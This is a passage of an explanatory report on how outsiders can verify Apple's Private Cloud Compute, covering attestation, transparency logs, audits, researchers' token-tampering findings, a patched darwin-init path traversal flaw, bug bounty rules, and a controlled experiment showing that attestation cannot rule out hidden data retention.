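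In a 2024 exchange with kfreds, Mike Hearn, a developer who had worked on projects using Intel's enclaves, favored a stricter rule. An outside auditor would examine every new version, and the user's device would refuse any version the auditor had not approved. Hearn wrote that most companies reject this because they fear it would slow them down. He thought Apple might manage it, since software that only runs a model is fairly small and rarely changes. PCC has since taken on many more tasks, so an auditor would now have much more to read for each release.

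### Source code that nobody can rebuild

Once Apple publishes the binaries, researchers have its source code for some components and the finished programs for all of them, but they can't show that the programs came from that source. A compiler, which turns source code into machine code, can give slightly different output depending on its version, its settings or the time of day, and any difference changes the hash. A reproducible build controls for these factors so that the same source always produces the same program.

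With reproducible builds, a reviewer could read the source, compile it, hash the result, find that hash in the log and know that an attested node is running the code they read. For PCC, this chain starts at the binary, so it doesn't show that the binary was built from the published source. For example, the published source for Apple's outgoing log filter might block every field that could hold a user's text, while the shipped program contained an extra exception that no one would find by reading the source.

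Outsiders might be able to learn what the software does by examining its binaries. But Dittmar and colleagues note that Apple's binaries contain no symbols, the names that programmers give to functions and variables, so a reader has to work out what each piece does. This is manageable for one small program but very laborious for an operating system that changes with every release. Trail of Bits worried in 2024 that the software images would be difficult or even impossible to analyze where they involve Apple's custom machine learning hardware.

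Source code can mislead even if it matches the binary. Dittmar and colleagues found a token check in the published code that the live service apparently skips, perhaps because of a setting. Reproducible builds wouldn't have revealed the skipped check, but they would have ruled out the possibility that Apple had compiled different code.

kfreds thinks logs, attestation and reproducible builds are each useful but much stronger together, because users could then audit the source code of a remote system after the fact. kfreds also suggested installing an ordinary software package only if three separate build services have signed the same pair of hashes, one for the source and one for the resulting build. An attacker would then have to corrupt all three services.

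Tinfoil uses a simpler arrangement, in which GitHub's servers build the program from public source code and produce a signed record that links the code to the expected measurement. Customers have to trust GitHub's build process, but they don't have to rely on Tinfoil's own claim about which code was used.

Both ideas require source code that outsiders can see, and Apple has kept most of its code private. *πCreds* (Breckenridge, Fábrega and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to check code while keeping it secret. A language model inside an enclave reads the code, and the enclave signs a statement of what the model concluded about that exact version, for instance that a payment service deletes card numbers after use. The statement is only as reliable as the model's reading, and the paper warns that people seeking such a statement may tailor the material to mislead the model. Someone would also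 still have to show that the running program was built from the version the model read.

### The Virtual Research Environment

The VRE lets researchers watch the software run instead of relying only on its files. Apple says researchers can use it to list the releases, check that the log is consistent, download the binaries, start a release in a virtual machine, send requests to it, and modify or debug it. They must first accept a license and change a security setting on the Mac to let it run research systems.

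Starting a release this way gives something close to a PCC node, with these differences:

| | Production node | VRE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Applications and background services | As released | Identical |
| Boot process and kernel (the core of the operating system) | As released | Adapted to run in a virtual machine |
| Secure Enclave | A separate processor in the chip | A virtual copy |
| Graphics processor | The node's own | The Mac's, through macOS |
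| Models | Apple's production models | Demonstration models |
| Debugging and changes to the code | Ruled out by design | Allowed |

A researcher could use the virtual machine to test Apple's promise not to keep requests after answering them. They could send a request containing an unusual phrase, wait for the answer, and then search the machine's memory, its disk and any logs that leave it. If the phrase turned up in a log, that release would have a serious problem. If it didn't turn up anywhere, that would be encouraging but weaker evidence, because a busy production node may have a different configuration and handle many requests at once.

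The VRE also allows changes that no production node should. Husain and Nguyen say researchers can install their own software packages, give programs any permission they like and alter the security settings. The guide's contents list describes a feature called "shadow tunneling", which replaces an application with one the researcher controls to provoke unusual behavior from the rest of the system. Researchers can therefore test what would happen if one component were malicious, instead of waiting for a bug to show up.

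Researchers can use the VRE to study the software on a node, but they can learn little from it about how Apple operates the service, because a virtual machine on a Mac has no load balancer, relay or fleet of other nodes. For PCC on Google Cloud, Apple plans to give researchers access to live nodes in a research mode, which would at least let them study the software on the actual hardware.

### Whether any of this covers the model

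Users have much less evidence about which model answered them. Apple promises to log the measurements of all code and says that the attestation includes all code on the node. It mentions the model files separately, saying only that they have the same integrity protection as the code. That protection should prevent a node from loading altered weights, but it doesn't tell an outsider which weights the node has loaded.

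Apple's announcement doesn't make clear whether the attestation or the log includes a hash of the production weights. Husain and Nguyen treat the weights, the configuration and "codeless cryptexes" as items a reviewer has to examine in addition to the binary. (A cryptex is a sealed package that Apple adds to the operating system, and a codeless one contains data but no program.) The guide's contents list also refers to assets that Apple distributes to nodes from the cloud. The safest reading is that Apple protects the weights from tampering, but an outsider can't rely on the log to identify them.

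Nobody outside Apple can inspect the production weights either, so Dittmar and colleagues could only send the model questions. Each request specifies a model by name, such as "instruct_server_v1.base", but Apple could attach the same name to new weights. To check that the model hadn't changed during their tests, which ran from December 2025 to early March 2026, the team repeated some of the requests and compared the answers. This would catch a new model but could easily miss a small adjustment that affected only a few kinds of question.

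For privacy, the weights matter less than the code around them as long as the model only produces text for the user, because a model can't open a network connection unless the software lets it. The weights matter more once the model can use tools, as PCC's newer agents do, because they then influence which data goes where. Husain and Nguyen include tool calls among the things to review.

Identifying the weights is fairly easy. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a system in which the server's software image contains the expected version of the model and the hashes of its files. The attestation covers the image, so it also covers these hashes. Anyone who verifies the attestation, and has confirmed that the software checks the files against the hashes before loading them, knows that the server is using the exact weights that match those hashes. A hash doesn't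 reveal the file it came from, so Apple could publish such hashes for PCC and still keep its models secret.

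## What auditors and researchers have found in the live system

Outsiders have investigated whether Apple's staff follow its procedures and whether its software behaves as described, neither of which Apple's documents can establish. Accountants from Ernst & Young examined how Apple admits new servers to the fleet. A university team reverse-engineered the software on the user's device and sent altered tokens to the live service. Drinor Selmanaj, founder of the security firm Sentry, used the Virtual Research Environment (VRE) to search the node software for flaws and found a serious one. Their access differed so much that none of them was likely to find what the others did.

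### The audit of new servers

Phones send users' requests to nodes that Apple has certified, so an insider who certified a false node could collect those requests. Ernst & Young's SOC 3 reports are the main outside evidence on whether Apple guards against this.

The April 2026 report, which EY signed on June 25, covers May 1, 2025 to April 30, 2026. It includes Apple's description of a provisioning "ceremony", a scripted procedure that may certify thousands of nodes at a time. Apple keeps its certificate authority, the system that signs the certificates, offline. The signing keys are in hardware security modules, devices that can use a key without revealing it. Each ceremony needs a quorum of staff from three separate Apple teams and runs roughly as follows:

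1. The staff confirm that they have an approved version of the toolkit, a program that automates most of the steps.
2. The toolkit puts every node through five checks.
3. Each node that passes all five gets a signing request.
4. The offline authority signs the requests, which gives those nodes their certificates.

The ceremony also includes a check that the hardware security modules have issued no certificates at any other time.

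The checks are meant to show that a node arrived exactly as it left the factory. Apple says it requires a record of who has held the hardware throughout its life, genuine and untampered Apple chips, and a configuration that meets its published policies. The toolkit also requests each node's software measurements and compares them with the transparency log, much as a phone does later.

EY studied Apple's policies, tested how the controls worked in practice, and concluded that the controls were effective throughout the period. The toolkit helps with this kind of testing because it can run a single check on a single node and print the full exchange, and an examiner can then repeat the check by hand. But the records behind the answers are presumably Apple's own. Repeating a check would show that the toolkit reports those records accurately, but it would be much weaker evidence that the records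 are true.

This is still the best available answer to the objection that Apple vouches for its own machines. A single corrupt employee would need help from two other teams to certify a false node, and a certificate issued in secret should show up at the next ceremony. The quorum offers less protection against Apple itself, because all three teams answer to the same management and a court order to the company would bind them all.

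EY offers "reasonable assurance", the auditing profession's term for a high but not absolute level of confidence. It doesn't list the tests it ran, the number of ceremonies it attended or any exceptions it found. Readers therefore have to trust the firm's conclusion, which is the kind of trust that PCC's cryptography is supposed to make unnecessary.

### What the auditor left out

Apple's management sets the boundaries of the examined system and chooses which criteria apply. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants offers five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Apple chose security, processing integrity and confidentiality. Leaving out privacy looks odd for a service that Apple promotes mainly on privacy, although the confidentiality commitments partly overlap with that category. They repeat the promise to delete request data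 and describe a Restricted Execution Mode, which a node enters before it handles user data and which limits the programs that can run.

EY's examination covered only provisioning, not what nodes do with requests. EY gave no opinion on Apple's AI services or on its wider management of cybersecurity risk. The system description also leaves out users' devices, the accuracy of answers and requests sent to ChatGPT.

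Physical security is another gap in the audit. Apple rents space from the data center companies Digital Realty, Equinix and NEXTDC, and relies on them to secure the buildings. It expects them to approve each person's access, withdraw it within 24 hours when someone leaves, review access every quarter and keep camera footage for 90 days. EY did not test whether they do. Apple reads the companies' own audit reports once a year, but readers have to rely on those other auditors, whose findings the PCC report does not reproduce. The gap matters because Apple's own threat model includes an attacker with physical access to a server.

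Apple posts the reports on its public website, but EY allows only Apple, members of Apple's Security Research Device Program and Apple's enterprise customers to rely on them. Anyone else may read a report only if they agree not to rely on it, to give up any related claims against EY, and not to mention EY in connection with it in a public document. Regulators are not among the permitted users, so an authority that wanted to use a report as evidence would presumably have to negotiate its own terms.

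The four reports on Apple's list cover 21 continuous months, beginning on July 31, 2024. In the earliest, EY gave the same opinion in the same words, apart from the dates. None covers PCC on Google Cloud, because the last report's period ends in April 2026 and Apple announced the expansion in June. On September 8, the Swedish version of Apple's list still ended with the April report.

The next report, for the year to July 31, 2026, would be the first whose period includes the Google servers, but it could still leave them out. Apple's system description defines the trusted hardware as the node's Apple chip, so Apple would have to rewrite that definition before an auditor could examine servers built from Intel and NVIDIA parts.

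### What a research team learned from the user's device

Dittmar and colleagues had no special access to Apple's servers. They worked mainly on a Mac mini, where they turned off System Integrity Protection, which normally stops even the owner from altering system software. They confirmed their findings about the software on an iPhone that Apple supplies to security researchers. The team watched the messages between the Mac's background programs while the Notes app summarized a text. They also extracted PCC's tokens from the keychain, the Mac's store of credentials, and changed them to see how the servers would react.

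The team's most important finding is that Apple's client software follows the published protocol, at least in the versions they studied. PCC's privacy depends on this, since the log and the certificates would be pointless if the client skipped the attestation check. The team did not report trying to fool that check with a false attestation, so their work does not show how well it would withstand an attack.

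The tokens were less tidy. Each request carries a single-use token and, in its encrypted part, the device's long-lived credential. The team tried five kinds of change:

| What the team changed | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| Swapped in another Mac's credential, its single-use tokens, or both | The service worked in all three cases |
| Altered the expiry date stored on the Mac for tokens that had expired | The request failed |
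| Sent the same single-use token again | It worked between two and five times, then stopped |
| Replaced the whole credential with zeros | The request failed |
| Replaced individual fields of the credential with zeros | The node accepted a blank type, nonce and signature, even all at once, but rejected a blank challenge or key identifier |

The reuse of single-use tokens mostly weakens Apple's control over how much people use the service, since Apple's normal client uses each token once. It does not give anyone access to another person's text. To block every reuse, Apple's gateways have to store each spent token until it expires. If several gateways share that list with a short delay, a token could work a few times before all of them have the updated list. The paper does not establish the cause, although the team restarted the Mac and discarded the credential to rule out a connection that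 had stayed open.

The missing signature check is harder to excuse. The published source code contains the check, but the live service accepted credentials whose signature was all zeros. An attacker still needs a valid single-use token, so the flaw doesn't open PCC to everyone. It would matter if Apple started using the credentials to block abusive devices, because an abuser could send a fake one.

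### A link that Apple built and did not use

The swapped tokens also exposed something about the design. Apple based its tokens on Privacy Pass, an internet standard for anonymous credentials. In that standard, each token contains a nonce, a number that the device picks at random. In Apple's version the device calculates the nonce instead:

nonce = SHA-256(credential ‖ salt)

SHA-256 is a widely used hash function, the salt is a value stored with each single-use token, and ‖ joins two values end to end. Someone who sees only the nonce can't work backwards to the credential, but anyone who has the credential, the salt and the token can repeat the calculation and confirm that they belong together.

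According to Apple's documentation, this was so that the node could verify that the single-use token came from the credential in the same request. That check would have rejected a credential from one Mac combined with tokens from another, but those requests went through. Apple had therefore added a way to link tokens to a device but was not using it for its stated purpose at the time of the tests.

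The loss of privacy depends on who can see the pieces. Apple gives all three only to the node that processes the request, which could already recognize the device by its credential. The salt adds a further risk if records leak from more than one place, because someone with data from a node could use it to match a request to the token that passed through the gateway. The user is safe as long as the node deletes everything, which is the promise outsiders find hardest to test.

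Dittmar and colleagues reported their findings to Apple before submitting the paper. Apple thanked them and clarified its documentation, but did not change the protocol or the checks. That is a reasonable response to a token that works three times instead of once, but less satisfying for the signature, because Apple had already written the check and apparently only needed to switch it on.

### Testing for memory, and testing the model

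The team also looked for signs that PCC retains information from users' earlier questions. PCC has no public interface for other developers' apps, so they wrote a chat program that imitated one of Apple's own apps. Their program sent each question without the earlier conversation, which most chat programs include, so a reply that drew on a previous question would have shown that the server had kept information from it. They found no such replies.

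This is useful evidence that the service does not build up a profile and use it in its answers. Such a test can't prove the privacy claims, though the paper's introduction suggests it could, because a server could copy every request to a disk, never consult the copies when answering, and still pass. To catch that, someone would have to examine the node's software or the node itself.

The team could also use the chat program to test the model's abilities, but Apple's usage limits made this difficult. One credential yielded enough tokens for about 1,000 requests a day. A second limit could disable a credential for one to two months, and the team once triggered it with 400 consecutive requests in a day. At 1,000 requests a day, a 12,000-question test would take twelve days for each way of asking the questions. The team got around this by collecting credentials from several devices in their lab,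 each of which could obtain six in a row before Apple's servers refused to issue more.

The researchers tested the model on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general and professional knowledge for which Apple had published scores. With five worked examples before each question, as in Apple's 2024 test, the model scored noticeably below Apple's figure. When they asked it to reason step by step first, its score fell between Apple's 2024 and 2025 results. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version, the model sometimes got stuck reasoning endlessly on engineering, physics and chemistry questions.

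Dittmar and colleagues suggest the gap could come from differences in the test version, settings or prompting, or from a model in PCC that isn't quite the one Apple had tested. They suspect that settings matter most, but they couldn't rule out a different model. A regulator would have the same problem if an auditor's score differed from the developer's published score. Unless someone could confirm that both tests used the same weights, neither side could prove much.

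The results may also be out of date. In June, about three months after the benchmarks ended, Apple announced new models built with the technology behind Google's Gemini. Apple may no longer use the tested model for many requests, and the paper's conclusion that Apple had its own model applies to the period of the benchmarks.

### A flaw in the first program to run

Selmanaj could examine PCC in a way that neither the accountants nor the university team could, because the VRE let him run its node software and change the environment it ran in. Belfiore (2026) reported in *Il reçoit 150 000 dollars pour avoir réussi à hacker Apple* that Apple paid him $150,000 for finding the flaw. The flaw is catalogued as CVE-2026-20685.

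His own account, Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026), locates it in darwin-init, the first program to run on a node once the core of the operating system has loaded. This program fetches the node's configuration, then downloads and installs the sealed packages that contain the rest of the system. It runs as root, with the highest ordinary permissions, before the services that enforce the node's usual restrictions have started.

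The flaw is a path traversal bug. An archive, such as a zip file, contains a name for each file inside it, and a badly formed or malicious name can point outside the folder where the program is supposed to unpack the archive. Programs should reject such names, but darwin-init did not. An attacker who could supply a malicious archive could therefore place files elsewhere on the node's data volume, where they would remain when the node went into service.

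Researchers could see part of the weakness in the portion of the source code that Apple had published. The function that should have validated the packages' configuration was empty.

Selmanaj used the flaw to redirect a node's operational data to a server he controlled. According to Cyber Security News' *Apple Private Cloud Compute Flaw Enables Root File Writes*, this included:

- the app that had made a request and the kind of task
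- identifiers for requests and information about groups of devices
- the number of tokens, or pieces of text, that went into the model and came out
- how long the model took to respond

The list doesn't include the text of requests or answers, but it could still be revealing. The number of input tokens shows roughly how long a request was, so an attacker might learn that someone had just sent a very long document from a particular app. Comments in Apple's source code marked some of this information as unsuitable for public logs.

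### How serious was it?

MITRE (2026), which runs the public catalog of software flaws, published the record on May 18. The record describes a leak of sensitive information to "an attacker in a privileged network position". Such an attacker already controls part of the network that ordinary users can't reach, such as a connection inside the data center. An iPhone user on the internet could not have used the flaw in this way.

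That condition would make the flaw fairly unimportant in many products, but it is less reassuring here because PCC is supposed to protect users even from people inside the operation. An employee, or an intruder who has broken into Apple's network, might have a privileged position. Target diffusion would still limit the damage from one altered node to a small share of requests.

MITRE's record lists the flaw's severity as 6.5 out of 10, or "medium". Cyber Security News attributes this rating to Apple, but the record attributes it to CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. CISA rated the effect on confidentiality as high and the effect on integrity, which concerns unauthorized changes, as none. The integrity rating seems inconsistent with Selmanaj's account, in which an attacker could write files with root permissions. Rating the effect on integrity as high would raise the score to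 8.1, or "high". CISA may have based its score on Apple's description, which mentions only the leak.

Selmanaj tested the flaw only in the VRE, not on Apple's production servers. A researcher using the VRE controls the node's configuration and network from the start, so his experiment showed what the flaw allowed once an attacker had that control, but not how hard it would be to get it in an Apple data center. CISA recorded no known exploitation when the record came out.

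Apple fixed the flaw in release 5E290.3 by improving how the software validates file paths. The record lists every earlier release as affected.

The most troubling finding, reported by Cyber Security News, is that a node's attestation confirmed that the approved software and packages were in place but didn't measure the files on the writable data volume, some of which affect how programs behave. If an attacker changed those files, the node would still produce the same software measurements as a clean one, and a phone would have no basis for refusing it. The improved path validation blocks the attack route that Selmanaj found. But MITRE's record mentions no change to what attestation measures, so another flaw that let an attacker write to the same volume might be just as hard for a phone to detect.

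### What Apple pays for

Selmanaj's award came from Apple's bounty program, which pays researchers who report flaws privately. PCC has had its own categories since October 2024:

| Starting point | What the researcher has to show | Maximum reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Remote attack | Running any code with any permissions | $1,000,000 |
| Remote attack | Getting a user's request data, or sensitive information about requests, outside PCC's protective boundary | $250,000 |
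| Privileged network position | Getting request data or other sensitive information about the user outside that boundary | $150,000 |
| Privileged network position | Running code that the attestation does not cover | $100,000 |
| Mistake in deployment or configuration | Accidental disclosure of data | $50,000 |

Selmanaj received the maximum for taking sensitive information from a privileged network position. The same leak, done remotely, could have earned up to $250,000. The token faults that Dittmar and colleagues found don't fit neatly into any of the categories, because they don't expose any user's data by themselves. However, Apple promised at launch to consider any issue with a significant effect on PCC.

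Apple's category page still listed the same PCC reward amounts in October 2026. In October 2025, Apple had doubled the top award in its wider bounty program to $2 million, for chains of flaws like those used in sophisticated commercial spyware. Apple described the PCC rewards as comparable to those for iOS when it introduced them, but the largest is now half the largest reward for an attack on a phone. PCC researchers normally can't make up the difference with the standard bonuses because, according to Apple's guidelines, the server software has no beta releases and Lockdown Mode, the hardened setting for people at unusual risk, doesn't apply to it.

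In its guidelines, Apple asks for a reliable demonstration of the flaw and says it pays only the first person to send a complete report. A researcher who makes the flaw public before Apple fixes it loses the reward. This gives Apple time to protect users, and Apple says it resolves most reports within 90 days. It also means the public normally learns about a PCC flaw on Apple's schedule.

### Too many reports

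AI has made it much easier to produce a plausible report of a flaw, whether or not the flaw exists. Under its guidelines as of June 2026, Apple may stop processing reports for 180 days from anyone who repeatedly submits unvalidated findings, including those from AI tools. More than two pauses can lead to permanent removal from the program.

In August, Apple went further and limited how many new reports a researcher can have open at once. 9to5Mac reported that anyone who reaches the limit faces a 30-day wait. MacRumors' *Apple Limits Bug Bounty Submissions After Flood of AI Slop* (2026) attributes the change in its headline to worthless AI-generated submissions, but also notes that iOS 26.6 fixed almost 90 vulnerabilities, some credited to Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex Security. AI tools also find real flaws, and the cap holds back reports of those too.

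9to5Mac also summarized a Financial Times report about Bynario, a seven-person start-up that uses AI to find vulnerabilities. The company had reported eight flaws to Apple in 2025 and five in 2026 when it found its submissions blocked. One of its unreviewed findings was a series of flaws that could give an attacker full control of a Mac. Apple contacted the company after the newspaper inquired.

The case concerned Macs, not PCC, but the rules apply to the whole bounty program. Apple plans to use the same program to provide its promised access to live nodes on Google Cloud, so a researcher whom Apple has paused may soon lose a way to examine the hardware as well as the chance of a reward. Apple has understandable reasons to keep out people who waste its engineers' time, but it would also be deciding who gets to inspect its servers.

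### Correctly logged, and still faulty

The flaw Selmanaj found affected every release before 5E290.3, so nodes almost certainly ran faulty software during at least part of the year that EY examined. This doesn't make EY's favorable opinion wrong, because EY lists vulnerabilities in the design of components among the things that controls may fail to catch, and the ceremony was not a code review.

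The checks could all have worked as intended. Apple had properly logged the faulty release, so at the ceremony the toolkit would have found that the node's software matched the log. A phone would later have found the same match. Both checks are good at catching software that Apple didn't approve, but they can't catch a mistake in approved software. A stricter ceremony or a better log would not have changed that.

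Finding these faults took deliberate searching and the right access. Selmanaj relied on the node software and tools that Apple had released. Dittmar and colleagues had to experiment on the live service to investigate the reused tokens, because the VRE has no copy of Apple's gateways. Apple fixed the flaw in darwin-init and paid for the finding, but it responded to the mismatches in the token checks only by clarifying its documentation.

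About nineteen months passed between the public release of the VRE and the public record of the flaw, and phones accepted the affected releases in the meantime. Those releases stay in the log, so Apple has to retire them some other way, perhaps by no longer approving them for its nodes.

Researchers can identify the affected releases by comparing the log's entries with the number of the corrected release, and they can download whichever faulty versions Apple has published. They can't find out whether anyone used the flaw on a real node, because any planted files would have been on a volume that the attestation did not measure, inside machines that only Apple could examine.

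## What attestation proves about behaviour: a controlled test

The flaw in darwin-init was accidental, and nodes running it still passed every check. Phones would also accept a release that deliberately and secretly kept users' data if Apple approved and logged it, because attestation and the log establish which program a node is running but not what the program does.

*Semantic Remote Attestation* (Haldar, Chandra and Franz, 2004) described this limit two decades before PCC, when attestation already worked in much the same way. The paper states that "Cryptography is good at certifying entities -- it is not suitable for certifying behavior." Its example is the email program Outlook 5.1. People who check that a distant computer is running Outlook 5.1 want to know whether the program follows some security policy, and they infer that it does because the vendor says so.

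Haldar and colleagues also noted that patches multiply the versions a verifier has to recognize. Ten optional patches can produce 1,024 different programs. PCC mostly avoids this because Apple chooses every release. They considered attestation well suited to closed systems of that kind, such as cash machines and game consoles. Another drawback is that attestation gives no information about a program's later state or the data it is working on. The darwin-init flaw showed that Apple's control of the releases didn't solve that problem.

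The paper's solution was to put a trusted virtual machine, similar to the one that runs Java programs, on the distant computer to execute the code and enforce the remote party's policy. It could, for example, require a program to use a restricted interface that allows no arbitrary network connections, and it could monitor the program as it ran. The virtual machine would still need an ordinary attestation, so somebody would have to study that one program, but it could then attest to the behaviour of many others.

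This works best with portable code such as Java bytecode, which preserves much of a program's structure. Haldar and colleagues thought native machine code was too low-level for it. PCC nodes run native code that Apple compiles in advance, and a neural network's weights have even less readable structure, so PCC couldn't simply adopt the idea.

Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (2005) described another proposal, by Ahmad-Reza Sadeghi and Christian Stüble. A trusted third party would link a property to particular software configurations, and a machine could then prove that it had the property without revealing its exact configuration. That might suit a company that wants to keep its software private. The third party would still have to find out whether those configurations had the property.

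### A photograph that PCC signs

In September 2026 Apple introduced Apple Reference Image, an optional camera mode on the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max for people who need to show that a photograph is real (Apple, 2026). The mode uses PCC, and strangers rely on what a node did with data they can't see. According to MacRumors' *iPhone 18 Pro Introduces 'Apple Reference Image' to Verify Photo Authenticity* (2026), the mode was not available in China at launch, and people in the EU could develop and view such images but not capture them.

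A camera sensor's raw output isn't a viewable picture. Software has to fill in missing colors, adjust the brightness and compress the result. If the phone did all this before anything signed the image, an attacker who controlled the phone could alter it first. If the sensor signed only the raw data, the signature wouldn't cover the picture that people look at. Apple therefore splits the work between the phone and PCC:

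1. In the factory, the sensor creates a signing key that never leaves it, and Apple certifies the matching public key. Apple also records which sensor and which Secure Enclave belong to the same phone.
2. When the user takes a photograph, the sensor signs the pixels before the operating system receives them. The Secure Enclave signs details that come from elsewhere, such as the digital zoom.
3. Signed timestamps from Apple establish the earliest and latest time at which the user could have taken it. The phone stores everything as a "digital negative".
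4. If the user chooses to develop the negative, the phone uploads it to PCC. A node checks the signatures, confirms that the sensor and Secure Enclave belong together, and uses a neural network to score whether the data look like the output of a real sensor.
5. The node produces a JPEG, and Apple's signing service signs it.

The phone collects a new timestamp every 15 minutes on average, so the time window is usually short, but it widens if the phone is offline. Rechsteiner (2026) explains in *«Apple Reference Image»* that if Apple can't verify the earlier timestamp, it uses March 31, 2026, because the feature didn't exist before then. The signature then supports a weaker but still true claim.

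### What the signature vouches for

A valid signature means that a genuine iPhone sensor captured the image within the stated period, and that PCC developed it without changing what it shows. Rechsteiner notes that the signature doesn't establish what happened in front of the lens. Developers on Hacker News and Reddit objected that someone could photograph a fake image on a screen, according to InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026). Sam Gregory of the human rights group WITNESS, whom Apple briefed before the launch, reports in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* (2026) that Apple's technical paper doesn't specify whether the neural network checks for photographs of screens.

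The signature also comes from Apple, not the node. The photographer's phone checks the node's attestation before it uploads the negative, as it would for any PCC request. A person who later views the picture appears to rely on Apple's signing service to sign only what PCC has validated. Experts can examine the software that develops the negative, according to passages of Apple's paper quoted in *Apple Reference Image* (Tsai, 2026). That doesn't give them any control over the signing key. The enclave audits that Schnabl and colleagues propose are more direct because the attestation itself is tied to the result.

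Apple can withdraw its endorsement of one photograph or of every photograph from a particular sensor. This requires a private record of which sensor took each photograph, according to the part of Apple's paper reproduced in *Apple's Verified Photography System* (Schneier, 2026). Apple's revocation service can therefore link two pictures to the same phone, though outsiders can't. Viewers' devices check for revocations in a locally stored list, so the check doesn't reveal which picture someone is looking at. A commenter on Schneier's blog worried that an attacker could compromise a journalist's phone to get the journalist's evidence revoked.

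### Why it resembles an audit

When PCC summarizes an email, the user is normally the only person who needs the answer, and can compare it with the original. But in an audit, the public would have to rely on a test result without seeing the model's weights or the regulator's questions.

Reference Image has a version of the two-way secrecy that an audit needs. The photographer's raw pixels must stay hidden from Apple, and Apple keeps the workings of its fraud-scoring network private. Gregory considers Apple's secrecy defensible because publishing the workings would help people fool the network. A regulator has a similar reason to hide its test questions from a developer.

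The resemblance is limited, partly because Apple still writes all the software. A reference image also reveals most of the secret input, since its purpose is to show the photograph. It mainly leaves out details that identify the phone and anything outside the chosen crop. An audit, by contrast, would have to compute a few published scores from billions of weights while revealing almost nothing else about them.

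The viewer needs to know that the JPEG is faithful to the negative, while the photographer needs to know that PCC kept nothing. A signature on the JPEG provides no evidence of the latter. Husain and Nguyen tested whether the checks on the node could provide that evidence instead.

### Two servers and 27 photographs

Researchers at California State Polytechnic University, Pomona, wrote two small server programs in Python. Both accepted a photograph and its metadata, resized and re-encoded the picture, and returned a JPEG. The first program kept nothing, while the second also saved, in the background, some data derived from the photograph.

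Each program ran in its own container, an isolated software environment on an ordinary computer, and a third container held the client that sent the photographs. The test used a signing key in place of Apple's trusted hardware and a signed hash tree containing both programs' measurements in place of the transparency log. The client applied the same acceptance rule as a phone using PCC.

Both programs passed these checks for all 27 public-domain photographs and returned JPEGs that were identical byte for byte. As a negative control, the researchers removed the second program's measurement from the log. The client then rejected that program, which showed that the client was not simply accepting everything.

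In this first version, the complete replies differed slightly because the second program put a different kind of hash in the record accompanying each photograph. The client ignored that field, so the result stands, but someone comparing the records would have noticed the difference. The researchers removed it for a later experiment with larger files.

Timing was a weaker clue. In five runs, the second program's median response was between 0 and 2.1 milliseconds slower. Over the internet, ordinary variation would probably hide this difference, and a real user would have no honest server to compare against. With photographs of about 1 to 94 megabytes, creating and saving the extra data took between 3 and 57 milliseconds. This was less than 7% of the processing time for every file except the smallest, where 4 milliseconds added about 19%.

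### How the saved data became a picture

The second program kept a gradient of about 48 KB for each photograph. Training a neural network means adjusting its numbers to reduce its errors, and a gradient records how the error would respond to a small change in each number. In this case the gradient encoded the photograph, though it didn't look like one.

The program shrank each picture to 64 by 64 pixels and used it for one training step on a tiny network. A neuron in the network's first layer multiplies every pixel value by a weight, adds up the results, and adds one further number, the bias. Raising the bias slightly raises the neuron's total by the same amount. Raising a weight by that amount raises the total by the amount times the pixel value. The gradient for a weight is therefore the gradient for the bias times the pixel value, which gives

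pixel value = gradient for that pixel's weight ÷ gradient for the bias

If the saved gradient is 0.3 for a weight and 0.5 for the bias, the pixel's value was 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. The calculation fails if the bias gradient is zero, so the program saved the gradients of the neuron with the largest bias gradient. Repeating the division for every color value rebuilt the small picture. The largest error in any pixel was 0.00000006, which the researchers attribute to rounding. They took the method from earlier research.

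A 64 by 64 picture has 12,288 color values (three for each pixel), which take up exactly 48 KB at four bytes each. The 48 KB gradient was therefore as large as an uncompressed copy of the picture, and it served the same purpose.

A picture of that size might be enough to recognize a scene, but not to read a page of text. A copy at 512 by 512 pixels needs about 3 MB, and a full-resolution copy of the 94-megabyte photograph needs about 1.5 GB. The exact recovery also depends on the network having a simple first layer and each gradient coming from a single photograph. Training on many photographs together would normally blend their gradients, so one division would no longer recover any of the photographs.

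The researchers could have made their point about attestation by saving an ordinary thumbnail. Using a gradient also showed how a true statement can mislead, because a company could say it had deleted every photograph while keeping training data equivalent to small copies.

### How much the experiment proves

Husain and Nguyen wrote both programs, built the log and authorized both measurements, so the client was bound to accept both programs. Testing another thousand photographs would not have strengthened that result. The experiment is best understood as a counterexample to the claim that attestation and logging are enough to rule out hidden retention. It does not estimate how likely Apple is to retain data secretly, and Husain and Nguyen state explicitly that they are not claiming Apple trains models on these photographs.

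The testbed also does not reproduce PCC. The second program wrote its data to a local disk. On a PCC node that data would become unreadable at the next restart, so a dishonest release would also have to send it out past the filter on outgoing logs. Apple also writes the filter and could weaken it in the same release, but that would leave more for an inspector to find.

Reference Image has a legitimate outgoing channel. According to the privacy notice that Husain and Nguyen examined, PCC sends Apple sensor identifiers and selected metadata about the photograph, and Apple may keep some information, such as photo IDs, after the user turns the feature off. Apple needs some records to revoke photographs later, so "PCC keeps nothing" is too simple a description of this service. This isn't evidence that Apple keeps pixels, and 48 KB of image data should be easy to notice among a few metadata fields.

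The best defence of Apple is that the experiment didn't include anyone inspecting the software. The two programs had different measurements, and Apple has committed to publishing the software behind every production measurement. A researcher could compare the second release with the first and ask why a photo-processing program now had a training step and wrote a new file to the disk. Code that computes gradients might look out of place on a server that only needs to run trained models, though finding it in Apple's binaries would still take considerable skill.

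### What the delay and the weights change

Where the 90-day delay in publishing binaries applies, a dishonest release could run and disappear before researchers had anything to examine. A million small pictures at 48 KB each would take up only about 49 GB, so storage would hardly limit what such a release could collect. Apple could largely remove the weakness caused by the delay by publishing every binary before any phone accepted it.

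Earlier publication wouldn't make neural weights easier to read. A reviewer can follow ordinary code to find the instruction that saves a file, but weights contain no such instructions. Husain and Nguyen point out that weights can make a program treat particular inputs differently without any visible branch in the code. The fraud-scoring network could in principle have learned to mark photographs of a certain person by slightly changing their scores, and a reviewer with the complete binary might see nothing unusual.

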